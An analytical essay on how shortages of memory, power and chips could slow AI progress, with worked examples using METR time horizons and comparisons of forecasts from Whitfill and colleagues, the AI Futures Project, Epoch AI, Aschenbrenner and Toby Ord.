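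Experiments are smaller runs in which researchers test new designs and training methods. Successful experiments let the next model learn more from the same compute. In total, experiments use far more chips than the final training run. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put the final run at a tenth of a developer's research compute in one version of their model. A company can spread experiments over many sites and older chips, so it doesn't need a gigawatt of power in one place to run them. A memory shortage hurts experiments mainly by reducing the number of new chips.

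Inference makes AI more capable because a model that works longer can solve harder problems. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a 2024 chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. A working month of 167 hours is then about a million tokens. Even with DeepSeek's compression, a context of that length takes up 70 GB, about a quarter of the memory on a chip with 288 GB. Agents can summarize or discard old context, but long tasks still make inference the use of compute that depends most on high-bandwidth memory. Inference is also the easiest use to adapt to a power shortage, because a company can serve customers from many small sites.

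### A worked example

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, the horizon doubles every 4 months, and compute grows fourfold a year. Reaching a horizon of one working month (167 hours) would then take log2(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings, in about 13.5 months.

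Now suppose compute growth falls to twofold a year. In log terms the growth rate has halved, because compute doubles once a year instead of twice. If all progress depends on compute, the horizon now doubles every 8 months and the wait is 27 months. If half of the progress would have happened anyway, the overall rate falls by only a quarter, and the wait is 18 months. The general formula is

wait = 13.5 months / (1 − s + s × r)

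where s is the share of progress that depends on compute growth, and r is the new growth rate of compute divided by the old one, both in log terms.

| Compute growth per year | Wait if all progress depends on it | Wait if half does |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 13.5 months | 13.5 months |
| Threefold | 17 months | 15 months |
| Twofold | 27 months | 18 months |
| None | Never | 27 months |

These inputs are illustrative. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it would be hard to tell when a model had reached a time horizon of 167 hours.

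The doubling time matters more than the starting point. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) makes this point. It calculates that AI would take about 4.8 years to go from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 model to a one-month horizon if the horizon doubled every 218 days. If it doubled every 4 months, the same eight doublings would take 2.7 years.

The example also assumes that growth stays slow. A temporary shortage would cause a much shorter delay. If compute doubles for one year instead of quadrupling and then returns to its old growth rate, it stays six months behind the old trend. If supply later catches up with the trend, that delay disappears.

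### What the published models assume

Whitfill and colleagues modeled a compute slowdown directly. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, includes slower compute growth in a larger model of AI progress. It described that model in *AI Futures Model* (2025) and updated it in mid-2026. Epoch's *AI in 2030* projects what happens if growth continues.

| Forecast | Assumption about compute | Delay |
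|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues, one-month horizon at 50% reliability | OpenAI's 2025 projection, with growth slowing from about 2028 | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, one-month horizon at 80% reliability | The same | 7 years |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Slower growth in compute and staff at the leading company than in its earlier model | About 1 year |
| AI Futures Project, mid-2026 | The December 2025 projections, unchanged | None stated |
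| Epoch AI | Training compute grows 4–5 times a year until 2030 | None before 2030 |

In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, an AI system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and algorithms improve as researchers run more experiments. With all growth rates in log terms,

horizon growth = e × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

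growth in algorithmic efficiency = k × growth in experiment compute

If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate g, horizon growth is e × (1 + k) × g. Halving g then halves the rate of progress, as in the worked example when all progress depends on compute.

The forecast works only if e stays constant as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because models within each family differ in size but share algorithms. Once they allowed for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in 30 data points, or 95% after they also corrected for models with too little training data for their size. They estimate e at about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

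The largest models fell a little below the line, which could mean that returns diminish. When Whitfill and colleagues included diminishing returns, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. Delays are longer for harder milestones because AI reaches them later, so more of the wait falls in the slow period.

They also tried a version in which algorithmic progress depends on research staff as well as on experiments. If staff numbers keep growing, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. In the worked example, the wait would then be about 24 or 25 months.

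The weakness of this approach is that its causal claim comes from the theory. Compute and time horizons both grew at nearly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and two steady trends can't show whether one causes the other. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* does find one change of pace, a slowdown in the growth of the largest language models' compute around mid-2020, when they caught up with other large AI systems. But METR's series contains too few models from before 2020 to show whether progress slowed as well.

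Recent progress also looks too fast for the model. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that puts k at about 0.95, which makes e × (1 + k) about 0.89. If compute grew fourfold a year, the horizon would double about every 7 months, which matches METR's long-run trend. For it to double every 4 months, compute would have to grow more than tenfold a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Even with better chips, that would probably buy only four or five times as much compute.

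Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suggests that progress sped up because companies began to expand reinforcement learning rapidly in 2024. They can't keep expanding it at that pace once it takes up most of their training compute, so he expected progress to slow toward its earlier rate.

The faster pace could also make the four-year delay irrelevant. METR credited a model with a horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026. If the horizon kept doubling every 4 months, it would reach one month by about the middle of 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins. The slowdown would then delay only later milestones, such as a one-year horizon.

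The one-year delay from the AI Futures Project is part of a larger revision. With median settings, its new model put the arrival of a "superhuman coder" in December 2031, five years later than its earlier model. Slower growth in compute and staff accounted for about one of those years. Another came from treating experiment compute as a separate input, and about two from a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before then.

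The AI Futures Project's forecasts are now conditional on AI developing as fast as technically feasible. They therefore leave out government delays, which could include pauses on data centers like the one in Texas. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, wrote in the mid-2026 update that he now expected more AI capital spending than when the group last revised its compute projections.

Epoch AI names shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons growth could depart from its trend, but doesn't expect them to stop it before 2030. Training compute could slow even without a shortage, because companies can't keep making training runs longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that growth would fall from 4.8-fold to 3.2-fold a year once runs reach a limit of one year. Its central estimate is that runs will reach that limit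 in March 2029, with a 90% range from early 2028 to late 2030. If all progress depended on training compute, a 4-month doubling time would then lengthen to about 5.4 months.

### This decade or much later

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that if AI doesn't reach human level within five to ten years, it may take far longer. He pointed to three gains that companies can't repeat indefinitely:

- Spending on the largest models has risen from around a million dollars and could reach $100 billion or $1 trillion by 2030. After that it could grow only about as fast as the economy, at roughly 2% a year.
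- Chips have improved unusually fast because designers specialized them for AI and moved to less precise numbers. By 2030 they will have used up most of those gains.
- AI research has been drawing in money and talented people very quickly. Algorithms should improve more slowly once most of the available researchers already work on AI.

He measured progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. He expected it to grow by about five powers of ten in four years, whereas Moore's law, the historical trend in ordinary chips, gave only 1 to 1.5 powers of ten in a decade. People are uncertain how much effective compute human-level AI requires. If effective compute grows by many powers of ten this decade and few in the next, most of the chance of reaching human-level AI falls in this decade.

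In an invented example, a forecaster thinks that human-level AI needs effective compute to grow by up to 12 more powers of ten, and considers every amount in that range equally likely. Effective compute grows by 1.25 powers of ten a year for four years, then by 0.25 a year. The chance that human-level AI arrives is therefore about 10% in each of the first four years and 2% in each later year. This gives a 42% chance of arrival within four years and a median arrival eight years away.

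If the slowdown starts one year earlier, the chance within four years falls only to 33%, but the median moves from eight years to twelve. A forecaster who reports only a median can therefore appear to change their mind dramatically in response to fairly small news.

The size of that jump depends on how sharply growth slows. Aschenbrenner's limit on spending also assumes that AI doesn't speed up the economy. Epoch AI cites a simplified economic model in which a large enough training run can automate all work. In that model, the best level of AI investment quickly rises to more than 10% of world output. Memory makers and utilities would still need years to expand, but the limit on spending would be much higher than Aschenbrenner assumed.

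### Toby Ord's slowdown

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects a slowdown even without a shortage of chips or power. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that AI developers need about a million times as much compute to halve a model's remaining error. At that rate, ten times the compute reduces the error by only about 11%. By Whitfill's estimate, the same increase makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. Both figures can be right, because a small reduction in error can go with a large increase in time horizon. If Ord is right, though, progress has depended on enormous increases in compute, and a shortage would slow it more.

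In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, Ord wrote that his predictions were "more about appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He expected a large batch of new compute to arrive first. METR's measurements could also keep rising because companies were spending more on inference, which wouldn't show up in a benchmark that doesn't account for cost. He added that reinforcement learning mainly improves skills that a computer can check, so benchmarks may overstate progress in other skills.

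So far the data are consistent with his prediction for 2026. Epoch AI reported in November that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks, had risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024. These data can't test his prediction for 2027.

The same data suggest that progress can withstand some slowing in the growth of chip supply. Growth in the computing power of chips sold fell sharply after 2023, yet since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the index has risen faster than the 6 points a year that Epoch finds for models without reasoning. Reasoning models may have provided a one-time gain, and frontier companies were adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. Still, a 2023 forecast of capabilities based only on chip sales would have predicted slower progress.

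### Better algorithms

The most common reply to both Aschenbrenner and Ord is that algorithms will keep improving. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates annual gains of about threefold from algorithms and 1.4-fold from hardware. Together they multiply effective compute by 4.2 each year, or tenfold every 1.6 years, even if AI investment stops growing as a share of GDP.

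The threefold figure comes from years when experiment compute was growing rapidly, so it might not hold in a shortage. The version of Whitfill's model that includes staff lets us estimate the effect. Suppose experiment compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, from better hardware, while research staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's has. Algorithms would then improve about 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, and a tenfold gain in effective compute would take about 3.1 years instead of 1.6. Progress would still be rapid, but only half as fast as the post suggests.

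The pace of past algorithmic progress is uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues use time horizons to estimate progress of 3.5-fold a year, but their 95% interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold. In their time-horizon paper, METR's researchers expect limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", with more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss.

### AI systems that do research

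AI could also make up for some of the lost progress by doing research itself. METR's researchers thought that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, and the best models may be close to that now.

Estimates of how much AI currently speeds up work vary widely. According to the AI Futures Project, METR found that AI made software developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought these figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees put their own speedup at about fourfold, though they have reasons to overestimate it. Kokotajlo estimates a twofold speedup for coding, with the gain above the unassisted pace doubling every five months. At that rate, AI would reach a 20-fold speedup, his threshold for fully automated coding, in about 21 months,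 or around spring 2028.

Automated coding wouldn't remove the need for compute. In the version of Whitfill's model that includes staff, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the effective research workforce would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold to keep time horizons growing at the old rate. AI workers might make that possible for a few years. But the formula assumes that more researchers can always substitute for missing experiments. If some ideas can be tested only in large runs, extra researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips.

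AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company will use 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. The AI Futures Project expects further gains in automated coding to matter less as experiments run short of compute.

People who expect a "software-only singularity" think AI could improve its own algorithms faster and faster without additional chips. If they are right, a shortage of memory or power could delay the start of that process but would have little effect once it began. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility by assumption, so the long delays they project are not evidence against it.

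### Moving compute between uses and companies

Even when the total supply of compute grows slowly, frontier AI companies can grow faster by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects its data center capacity to rise from 1.9 GW in 2025 to a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, slightly slower than the threefold rate of the previous two years.

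AI 2027 similarly assumed that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year while the world's total grew 2.25-fold, so the company's share would increase by about half each year. OpenAI's 1.9 GW was about 6% of the 30 GW that Epoch counted worldwide at the end of 2025. If its share grew at that pace, OpenAI would have nearly a third of the world's AI compute after four years. Competitors with their own memory contracts and powered sites would probably prevent that, but a leading company could still avoid much of the effect of a shortage for two or three years.

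A single training run has even more room to grow. Epoch's *AI in 2030* estimated that the largest runs used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI compute while they were running. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and installed compute grows 2.3-fold, that share would take about three years to reach 20%.

An AI company can move chips from serving customers to research. Epoch estimates that inference takes 60–80% of AI developers' compute. A company that cut inference from 70% to 55% of its compute would have 50% more for training and experiments. If supply grows fourfold a year, that equals about three and a half months of growth. The company could do this only once or twice, and it would lose revenue that pays for the next data center.

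A company can also save compute by dividing it better between training and inference. In Epoch's example, a developer who uses 100 units of compute for inference and 1 for training could get the same results from 10 of each, because a better-trained model needs less inference. Most large companies already have a much more even split than 100 to 1, so they have little left to save.

### How far to move a timeline on news of a shortage

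News of a shortage usually describes a delay to part of one year's new capacity, while AI timelines depend on compute growth over several years. In April 2026, Bloomberg published an article about US data centers' dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Within days, according to SemiAnalysis, other outlets were claiming that half of US data centers had been canceled. SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing dataset, also disputes the milder claim that half of that year's capacity would be delayed or canceled.

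Suppose half of the compute due to be added worldwide in a year had failed to arrive. A stock that would have quadrupled would instead have grown 2.5-fold, ending the year about four months behind schedule. A forecaster who thinks half of progress depends on compute would expect a delay of about two months. If he also thinks the report has a one-in-three chance of being true, he should move his timeline by less than a month.

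The memory shortage of 2026 deserves more weight, because buyers have put up deposits and accepted higher prices. Samsung and SK hynix reportedly plan to increase HBM shipments by 47% in 2027. If sales of new computing power grow at that rate, instead of 2.5-fold as in recent years, the world's stock of AI compute would grow about 1.9-fold instead of 2.5-fold, leaving it almost four months behind its trend at the end of 2027. Another year like that would put it about nine months behind at the end of 2028. These delays are probably overestimates, since new chips may do more work with each gigabyte of memory, and the leading companies would probably lose less than everyone else.

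A delay of four to nine months in compute would justify moving a forecast for 2028 later by perhaps two to nine months, depending on how much progress comes from compute. The uncertainty about the trend in time horizons is at least as large. Even without a shortage, the wait in the worked example rises from 13.5 months to almost 24 if time horizons double every 7 months instead of every 4.

Forecasters close to the supply chain mostly underestimated how fast supply would grow, which is a reason to stay toward the lower end of that range. But they were all working during a boom, so their record is little help in predicting what happens if investment falls.

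A larger change would require evidence that growth will stay low for several years. Such evidence could be that the memory plants due in 2027 and 2028 open late, or that the computing power of chips sold grows less than twofold a year for several quarters in a row. Even then, a forecaster should move a milestone expected in 2027 much less than one expected in 2035, because companies have already installed or ordered most of the chips that will determine what AI can do in 2027.
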